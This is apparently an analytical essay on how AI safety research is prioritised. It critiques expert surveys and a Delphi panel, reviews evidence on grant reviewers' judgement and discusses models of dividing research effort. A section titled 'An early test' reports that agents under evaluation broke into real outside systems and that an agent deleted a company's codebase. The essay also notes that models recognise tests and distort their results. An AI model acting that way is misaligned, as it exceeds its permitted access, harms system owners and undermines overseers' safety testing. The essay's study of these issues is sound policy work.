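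Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Multiplying the two average ratings gives the area's promise score, which has a maximum of 25.

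The tractability question improves on most priority-setting. It is about additional money, so it comes close to measuring what one more researcher would achieve, which ratings of importance miss. The answers are weak evidence, though, because so few raters gave them. The table shows the top five areas and five others discussed below, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
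|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, scheming and deception | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
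| 23 | Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 58 | Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

#### How much one answer matters

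Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it 5. Multiplying that by its tractability rating of 4.25 gives its score of 21.25. If one of the three had answered 4, the average importance rating would have been 4.67, and the area would have come third with a score of 19.83. The second-place ranking is just as unstable. If one of that area's three tractability raters had given it one more point, it would have come first with 21.78, and with one point less it would have come fifth with 18.67.

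Scores are much steadier when more people rate an area. Sixteen people rated the sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, so one changed answer on importance would have moved its score by only 0.27. But most areas had far fewer raters. Multi-agent security, which came eighth, had six or seven, and they agreed unusually closely. Even so, treating them as a random sample of experts gives its score a standard error (the typical error from asking so few people) of roughly 1.4 points. Raising the score by that much would move the area to about fourth place, and lowering it by that much would move it to about sixteenth.

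O'Brien and colleagues say their published list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the listed areas averaged less than 4 for tractability. Applying the rule as stated also produces 15 areas, but it replaces those two with research on communication between agents and research on accommodating several value systems.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while the theory of deep learning ranked at or near the bottom. But the low ranking for theory also depends on a handful of people, since each of the four areas in the category on understanding deep learning had three raters, presumably the same three. They had chosen the category as one they knew and still gave it low marks, so they are very unlikely to have been promoting their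 own field.

#### Tilts built into the method

The limit of $10 million and two years puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. Access control, which governs who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tied for third in importance among the 76 ranked areas but came 44th by promise score. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this problem, so they listed such areas separately and recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work. Anyone who uses only the main ranking will miss that advice. The word "measurable" may also have helped evaluations, because they produce measurements.

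They also left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or their tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Some of those fields have large literatures, so a lack of ratings doesn't show that an area is little studied. But the rule is especially likely to exclude small fields. If one in ten people replies, about 30 specialists must be invited to get three ratings, and a neglected area may not have 30 specialists in the world. The rule also excluded tests of whether AI can carry out AI research. A year later, the Singapore Consensus listed ways of measuring the automation of AI research among its priorities.

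In their comments, respondents suggested 16 directions that were not on the list, and O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign that the list was incomplete.

#### What the averages hide

Some middling averages come from sharply divided ratings. Twelve people rated verifiable and robust architectures, which means designing AI systems so that someone can prove they will behave safely. Their average score for tractability was 3.33. Only one set of answers fits the published average and variance (a measure of how spread out the answers are): five people gave 5, one gave 4, two gave 3, one gave 2 and three gave 1. The same calculation shows that at least seven of the twelve gave the area the top mark for importance. The area ranked 45th, but more people gave it that top mark than rated the first-placed area at all.

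The ratings for feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, follow a similar pattern. Its average importance rating was 3.43, close to the middle of the scale, but the figures show that none of its seven raters chose 3. At least four rated it 4 or 5, and at least two rated it 1 or 2.

For a funder, an area that five experts consider very tractable and three consider hopeless is quite different from one that everybody considers mediocre, but multiplying averages treats the two alike. In the first area, the optimists may know of an approach that the others have missed, or they may be attached to one that won't work. O'Brien and colleagues published a list of the ten areas with the most disagreement, so a funder can start investigating there.

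#### Whether the ranking adds anything

O'Brien and colleagues feared that without a ranking, funders and newcomers would follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing ideas, crowding out less publicised work that might do more good. They did not discuss whether a ranking could have the same effect. Their method raises the question, because they recruited largely through published papers and let respondents choose which categories to rate. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents favoured their own areas.

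They concluded that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still underfunded, because five of the 31 respondents who favoured these approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck. The conclusion may well have been true in early 2025, but they had not asked how much anyone was spending. They also noted that AI companies, non-profit groups and government institutes were already doing this work, and that Open Philanthropy had recently invited proposals for it, so a funder who followed the ranking would have been moving in the same direction as others.

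The survey drew fewer responses than hoped, and the paper recommends treating it as one piece of evidence among many. The paper also notes that the survey captured opinion at one moment, just as developers were beginning to release models trained to reason at length.

### The 2026 Delphi on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The organisers found them through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025.

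Each expert rated those of the 24 risks that they considered within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity on the scale of 1 to 5.

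| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

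The order of the top five means very little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. The probabilities also depend heavily on definitions. After a pilot, the organisers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but under much stricter definitions, one of which required about 800 million deaths.

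Letting people rate only the risks they knew also had drawbacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the ranking compares scores from different groups of people. When all 272 experts could pick up to three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although its specialists' ratings had placed it only 20th for severity. Only 27% of the experts picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

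#### Movement between rounds

The design fixed one weakness of Japan's surveys, which showed respondents totals but no arguments. Here, participants in later rounds could see histograms of the ratings, the written comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. In one summary, about AI that pursues its own goals, they could read that some colleagues expected sophisticated attacks on infrastructure while others doubted that AI had goals at all.

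It is unclear how many experts changed their minds. The main paper gives final estimates but doesn't report how far they moved between rounds, although this could be calculated from the public data. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which made leaving them unchanged the easiest option in rounds two and three. An unchanged rating could mean that the expert found the arguments unconvincing or was busy. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds.

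The panel also did not declare a consensus on which risks are worst. Saeri and colleagues set a consensus rule only for who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The rule required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to match it exactly. The paper gives that share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. They reasonably thought such a rule unsuitable for severity, because each expert had given a probability distribution instead of a single rating. They report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, so the headline figures are averages of widely differing estimates.

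#### From a ranking of risks to a ranking of research

Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the Delphi's results as a list of what to study first. They asked how bad each risk was, but not how tractable it was, which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

The difference between the two scenarios is an uncertain guide to which risks are tractable, partly because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. The experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, one of the largest reductions. The proportional reduction was larger for competitive dynamics, where companies or countries race to deploy AI, and the chance fell by more than half. The obvious remedies for a race are rules and agreements, so even this reduction doesn't clearly suggest a research project. The experts also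 had no common description of what pragmatic efforts would include, so each may have imagined different policies.

Risks and lines of research rarely match one to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one programme would cut the chance of catastrophe from the top-ranked risk by 0.1 percentage points, while another would cut the chance from each of four mid-ranked risks by 0.05 points. If the four risks are separate, the second programme does twice as much good. Better ways of monitoring AI agents might reduce several risks like this, but a ranking of risks does not reflect that benefit.

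The Delphi panel's fourth most severe risk was power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and control in the hands of those who own powerful AI. O'Brien and colleagues included one research area on technical methods for limiting it in their survey, but too few people rated that area for them to rank it. This could be because the problem is mainly political and research can do little about it, or because hardly anyone with the relevant skills has tried, and a funder can't determine which from either survey.

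### An early test

From July 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that agents under evaluation had entered real outside systems, in a number of cases during cybersecurity tests. These incidents raise the question of whether the recent exercises had prioritized containment during testing.

Song and colleagues, in the 2025 Singapore text's overview of risk assessment, call for secure evaluation infrastructure to allow thorough testing while protecting intellectual property and preventing model theft. The 2026 section on the same subject is about giving outside auditors access without exposing a developer's secrets. Both are concerned with theft of the model, not with the risk that it will reach somebody else's computers.

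The 2026 writers recommended sandboxing, which means limiting the ways an agent can act on the world. They described a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. But in their list of policy areas, they put sandboxing under agents in the economy, as protection for the agents' users. None of the three groups of priorities in their summary includes containment during tests. They did warn in the summary that models' ability to undermine control had become a major problem for safety testing, but mainly because models that recognise a test can distort its results.

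O'Brien and colleagues included no research area specifically about containing a model under test. The closest were environment isolation, which ranked 23rd and was mostly about protecting weights, and preventing models from copying themselves to outside systems, which ranked 58th. Experts rated both as important, but low tractability scores lowered their rankings. Cyber evaluations ranked fifth. The 2026 Singapore paper also recommended harder tests of hacking ability, which increase the need for good containment. Anyone who followed the most prominent recommendations would have run more of these tests without a matching effort to make them safe.

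The exercises arguably anticipated part of this. The 2026 text included the right tool, and the Delphi panel had put dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves, at the top of its list. The experts recognised the hazard but paid much less attention to the possibility that it would first appear during safety testing. The second Singapore edition is dated the month the disclosures began, which left little or no time to respond to them.

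Whether a higher ranking for containment would have helped depends on how the agents got out. If someone connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, security engineers already knew the remedy, and the laboratory needed to check its settings. If an agent escaped from an environment that its developers had closed properly, containment is an open research problem and belonged near the top of the list.

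## Whether experts can tell which research will pay off

A Delphi panel or a workshop can only combine what its members already believe about which work will succeed. Grant review is a good place to check how accurate such beliefs are, because funders have decades of experts' scores and know what the funded projects produced. Reviewers judge single projects from detailed plans, which should be easier than rating a broad research area from a short description. But luck affects a single project more than a whole area, so the comparison isn't exact.

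### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers give the same application very different scores, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers rate and criticise the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

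This was a hard test because, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all of these applications, some straight away and others after revision. The result shows that experts have trouble ranking good proposals, but it doesn't show whether they can recognise bad ones.

Discussion led reviewers to agree within their panels, but not across them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After the panels met, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them, although their members were equally qualified. Most consensus exercises publish the view of a single panel, so readers can't see how much another panel's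 view would differ.

Reviewers seem to agree more in ordinary grant rounds, which include weak applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsh or lenient, so correcting for this would barely help. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

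Some funders report much closer agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union fellowship scheme, found that reviewers' agreement was generally very high even before they discussed their scores, and suggests that this may be partly because the applications were strong. That is plausible, but it also shows why agreement is an incomplete measure, since reviewers who give nearly every application a high mark will agree closely even if they can't tell which is best.

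Experts seem to agree more readily about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% for the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because if few applications clear the threshold, two people scoring at random will also agree mostly on rejections.

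### Whether better scores predict better results

The NIH's scores do help predict what a grant will produce. Each application receives a percentile rank among those its committee has reviewed, and lower is better. Among 137,215 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score about ten percentile points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work. These figures compare grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year. They also control for the applicants' publication records, earlier grants, career stage and institutions, so the reviewers had seen something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

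Reviewers were, if anything, better at spotting rare successes. The same drop in score was associated with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% of their year and about 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. This is evidence against the common complaint that reviewers pick safe work and miss breakthroughs, at least among funded proposals.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50%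 by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses can be reconciled. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants led to thousands of citations and many led to hardly any. A spread that wide makes a real difference in the average hard to see. An agency that makes thousands of awards should still want the extra 15%, but someone choosing five research directions would hardly notice it because luck would affect the results much more.

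Citations are also a poor measure of payoff. The people who cite a paper belong to much the same community as the people who scored the proposal, so shared enthusiasm can raise both scores and citations even if the work isn't useful. Patents provide a partial check because they depend less on academic fashion, and the patent results agree with the citation results.

### The missing results of rejected proposals

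Both analyses cover only funded grants. Most rejected proposals have no results to compare, and *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of them. This creates a problem statisticians call range restriction, in which a score can seem useless for predicting results among funded grants even if it would predict them well across all proposals.

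Suppose reviewers sort applications into ten equal groups by score. If the funder supported every project, 50% would succeed in the top group, 45% in the second, 40% in the third, and so on down to 5% in the last. The funder can afford only the top two groups. Those projects succeed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for projects chosen at random. But an analyst who sees only the two funded groups' success rates, 50% and 45%, might conclude that scores hardly matter.

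Fang and colleagues narrowed the range further by dropping the grants with worse scores, so their 1% is not an estimate of how well reviewers judge applications in general, and they don't claim it is. They accept that reviewers can tell very strong applications from the rest. Their argument is about borderline applications, which involve most of the hard decisions, and the evidence supports it.

Fang and colleagues cite a government report that 13% of project grants awarded from 2003 to 2007 had missed the normal cut-off for funding. If officials chose to fund the ones with strengths the scores had missed, the scores will look less accurate than they were. But these grants often received smaller budgets, which could lower their output and make the scores look more accurate.

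Analyses of funded grants also can't show whether reviewers rejected a whole class of excellent proposals. Li (2012) describes a partial solution for the NIH. Applicants for its large grants must already have done substantial preliminary work, which can be used to assess an application whether or not it was funded. But this measures the quality of the preliminary work, not what the applicants would have found with the money.

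### Proposals that are new to the reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues instead ran an experiment inside a real competition for research grants at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, from inside and outside the field of hormone-related disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals, for a total of 2,130 pairings. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities, and evaluators did not know who else was scoring. Because the assignment was random, differences in how evaluators scored the same proposal could not come from its quality.

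Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones, a large gap given that scores otherwise had a standard deviation of 1.7. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. They estimate that using only the closest experts would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

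Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount. Scores rose with novelty among proposals fairly close to existing work and fell only for the most unusual ones. Blinding can't remove this effect, because the evaluators were reacting to the ideas, not the applicants.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can randomly make a proposal novel without changing anything else about it. Boudreau and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations statistically, but they acknowledge that very novel work may have worse prospects on average, in which case its low scores would be accurate forecasts. Those scores could still mislead a funder looking for a few large successes, because two proposals with the same average prospects can have very different chances of an exceptional result.

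Published papers suggest that novelty widens the range of outcomes. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers varied more in how often others cited them. They were more likely than other papers to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

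This delay weakens the reassuring result about breakthroughs at the NIH. The study's citation counts stop in 2013, five years after the last grants began, which is too soon for some unusual work to have attracted citations. A follow-up after a few years can repeat the reviewers' mistake, because the rest of the field has not yet recognized the work's value either. A survey that judges an old research agenda by what is currently popular has the same problem.

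### When averaging helps

Averaging works well against errors that are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake gives no clue to another's. Some reviewers will be too kind to a proposal and others too harsh, and these errors partly cancel. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of an average:

reliability of k reviewers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.26, so three reviewers together would reach 0.51 and nine would reach 0.76. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the funders in earlier studies would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues had about five raters for each area of AI safety, which would give a reliability of 0.64 if they were as consistent as the Austrian reviewers.

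The formula says nothing about errors that everyone shares. If each expert's independent error has a standard deviation of σ, and all of them also underrate a proposal by b, the expected squared error of the average of n experts is:

b² + σ² / n

More experts shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first untouched.

In an invented example, a familiar project is worth 60 points and an unfamiliar one 70. Each reviewer's independent error on each project follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how often the better project gets the higher average score, first without shared bias and then with a shared bias that lowers every reviewer's score for the unfamiliar project by 15 points.

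| Number of reviewers | Better project wins, no shared bias | Better project wins, shared bias of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 36% |
| 16 | 92% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99% | 4% |

If reviewers share a bias against unfamiliar projects, a larger panel does worse than a single reviewer, because one reviewer's random errors give the unfamiliar project a reasonable chance and averaging removes those errors. Nobody could detect the problem by measuring agreement between panels, since two panels of 100 would nearly always pick the same wrong project. Dalkey's argument for using the median doesn't solve this. It guarantees only that the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers, and all of those answers may be off in the same direction.

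The effect of this bias depends on its size. If reviewers underrated the unfamiliar project by only five points, it would still be ahead on average, and a larger panel would favour it more reliably. The novelty effect that Boudreau and colleagues found is large enough to reorder closely matched proposals, but not to get an obviously excellent one rejected. They also conclude that tallying many opinions has limits. They found signs that the experts closest to the topic ranked the best proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less expert group did.

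### Safety researchers judging safety proposals

AI safety now has its own study of this kind, although it was designed to test AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same research proposal as experienced safety researchers in each of 92 pairs. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

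Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the conversation 68% of the time, but only 65 of the 353 preferences were that confident. Across all 353, agreement with outsiders was 49%, so discussion by itself had not brought the researchers closer to colleagues they hadn't spoken to. Carnes and Pier had found much the same with their panels.

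Baig and colleagues limited the final 92 pairs to confident judgements in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. *TASTE*'s announcement on LessWrong also gives a stricter comparison, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% on 50 such pairs. Both figures describe the easier cases, because the selection removed most of the pairs on which people were unsure.

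In the recorded discussions, about 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier work. Conversation can fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More discussion is unlikely to settle the disagreements about facts, but an experiment might. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so experts given a week might do better. Some of the researchers also judged topics outside their specialty.

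The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, about the highest score that random guessing would plausibly produce. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, the lowest at about 41%. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been allowed to discuss their judgements. Baig and colleagues had also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed to ignore this.

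None of these figures measures whether anyone can recognise research that works, because nobody carried out the proposals and compared the results. Ten researchers could agree perfectly and all be wrong, and a model could disagree with every label because it chose the better project each time. Baig and colleagues chose to measure agreement because much safety research concerns future systems and has no results to check yet.

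*IdeaTaste* (2026) is a much larger study with a similar limitation. It gave AI agents the literature of a field up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers the field published in 2026. The agents often found the same general directions as people did, but not the concrete approaches people went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones were less likely to succeed, and gave the worst ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* interprets these ratings as a sign that the unshared ideas were weak rather than overlooked. That may well be right, but experts biased against unfamiliar ideas would have given the same ratings.

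### Predicting the results of AI experiments

A better test is to ask experts for a prediction and compare it with the result. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this with pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a model's safeguards, asking which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model that Wen's team had trained on earlier results and that could search the literature was right 64.4% of the time on the same subject and 77% across all subjects. Models of the time without this training did no better than guessing.

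So the descriptions and the earlier literature contained useful clues that the experts missed. The comparison was hard because both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a published paper, but funders face a similar choice after rejecting the hopeless proposals.

In another 2025 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues avoided the usual selection of ideas by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea. Reviewers had earlier rated the AI's ideas as more novel and exciting than the experts'. When reviewers judged the finished projects, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas, and their lead disappeared. These later ratings were still opinions, but they were informed by results. Some weaknesses in an idea seem to become visible only when someone carries it out.

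Other researchers have built tests of this kind of judgement for AI models. *TasteVal* (2026) aims to compare models' taste in experiments with that of human experts. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how fast AI papers will gather citations. Using citations avoids the need for expert judges but undervalues work that takes years to be appreciated.

Safety researchers could also check their own judgement against results. *TASTE* modelled its proposals on four-month projects for one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out all 50 proposals behind the 92 pairs, including those the experts rated badly, would therefore cost at most about $3 million in computing, plus the researchers' time. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as success, preferably before anyone sees the results.

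## When a research field gains from spreading its effort

Even if a panel ranked research directions perfectly, a funder would still have to decide how many people should work on each. Sending everyone to the top direction leaves nobody on the second, which might succeed if the first fails. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used simple models to study when a field does better by spreading out its researchers and when by concentrating them.

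### The best choice for one researcher and for the field

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines eighteenth-century chemists choosing between phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston theory by 51 to 49, until one experiment reverses the balance. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories at once. Anyone in charge of the chemists would rather keep some of them working on each theory, because a theory with such a small lead could easily be wrong.

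Kitcher thinks it makes sense for a chemist to believe one theory while working on the other only if the chemist takes colleagues' work into account. Someone who simply wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false.

The mathematics is easier when researchers choose between two methods of solving the same problem. In one of Kitcher's versions, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers has this form:

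p × (1 − qⁿ)

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and q is the fraction of the unrealized potential that remains after each new person joins. When q is low, the first few people achieve most of what can be achieved.

Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A, with p = 0.6, or approach B, with p = 0.2, and that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. With eight people on A and two on B, and q = 0.7, A succeeds with probability 0.565 and B with probability 0.102. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.435 × 0.898), or 61.0%. The table shows the same calculation for other divisions and for q = 0.95.

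| On A | On B | At least one success, q = 0.7 | At least one success, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 60.1% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 61.0% | 21.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.0% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.2% | 17.5% |

When q is 0.7, moving the ninth and tenth people from A to B is worthwhile, because they add less than two percentage points on A but would realise half of B's potential. When q is 0.95, moving them is a mistake, because A still has plenty of useful work for them. If researchers join one at a time, the first to choose B should be the seventh when q is 0.7 and the 36th when q is 0.95.

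A correct ranking would put A first in both cases, so it could not help a funder choose between them. The funder needs to know how quickly returns diminish. O'Brien and colleagues came close when they asked AI safety researchers what an extra $10 million would achieve in each area, but they did not ask how the answer would change after that money was spent.

The gain from spreading is also fairly small here, at less than three percentage points, and an even split does no better than putting everyone on A. The gain shrinks further if the approaches depend on the same assumption. Suppose B can work only where A would work too. With q at 0.7, putting eight people on A and two on B then gives a 57.1% chance of success, compared with 58.3% from putting everyone on A. A field may therefore be less diversified than its many projects suggest, because most of them could fail if one shared assumption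 were wrong.

Kitcher made the opposite simplification, that both methods cannot succeed. Success with B then never duplicates success with A, which strengthens the case for spreading. His rule is to divide N researchers whenever

ln(p₁ / p₂) < kN

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited effort, and k, equal to −ln q, measures how quickly they respond to extra people. In the example, the left side is 1.10. The right side is 3.57 when q is 0.7, so the field should divide, and the best division is seven and three. It is 0.51 when q is 0.95, so everyone should work on A.

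Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass of researchers. In his second formula, the first few researchers achieve little, then progress speeds up, then it slows as the approach nears its limit. If an approach needs all ten people to reach its full potential, putting them all on A gives a 60% chance of success. Putting eight on A and two on B gives only 54.7%, because the two on B realise about a tenth of its potential. A funder who spreads small grants over many such approaches may get very little from any of them.

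### Ambition and credit

Most researchers choose their own problems, so Kitcher asked whether selfish motives could divide the work sensibly. He supposed that when a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to win the prize. An ambitious researcher then has a reason to avoid a crowded method, even if it is the most likely to work.

When q is 0.7 in the example, each of ten people on A has a 5.8% chance of a prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so one person moves. Nobody else gains by following, and the field ends up with nine people on A and one on B. This split is better for the field than having all ten on A, though slightly worse than the best split. When q is 0.95, a lone researcher on B has a 1% chance of a prize, compared with 2.4% for each of ten people on A. All ten stay on A, which is also best for the field.

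Spreading effort one researcher at a time works less well for approaches that need a critical mass, because one person who switches to such an approach accomplishes almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to change direction and take a whole group along. This is an unusual argument for giving directors so much power over their students, and it depends on the directors not all following the same advice.

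Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate people and money among research programmes, and argues that this custom allocates them especially well when a second discovery of the same thing would bring society little extra benefit.

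Later philosophers have questioned the assumptions behind this defence. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that, once we consider how news of discoveries spreads through a community, the custom looks less like a fair reward for benefits produced and can put some people at a disadvantage. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the defence assumes findings replicate, meaning that others get the same result when they repeat the work. If the first reported success is a mistake, a second team's work is very valuable, but the custom gives that team little reason to do it.

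A consensus exercise can also weaken the incentive that Kitcher describes. In his model, a researcher who moves to B gives up only a place among the many people working on the more popular approach. If funders pay only for directions that the exercise ranks near the top, that researcher also gives up a salary, and a slightly better chance of a prize is unlikely to make up for it.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

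Kitcher's researchers know each method's prospects, but real researchers have to learn them from results. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, examined how the sharing of results affects what a field learns. In his example, four medical researchers are comparing an established treatment with a new one:

1. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think better, so only the last two test the new one.
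2. The new treatment really is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each of these results had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.
3. All four hear both results and revise their estimates. For each result, they multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. The most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 66% to 46%, and everyone else's is lower still.
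4. All four now work on the established treatment. Doctors already know how well it works, so further work on it gives no information about the new one, and the group never discovers its mistake.

Two unlucky results like these would occur 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

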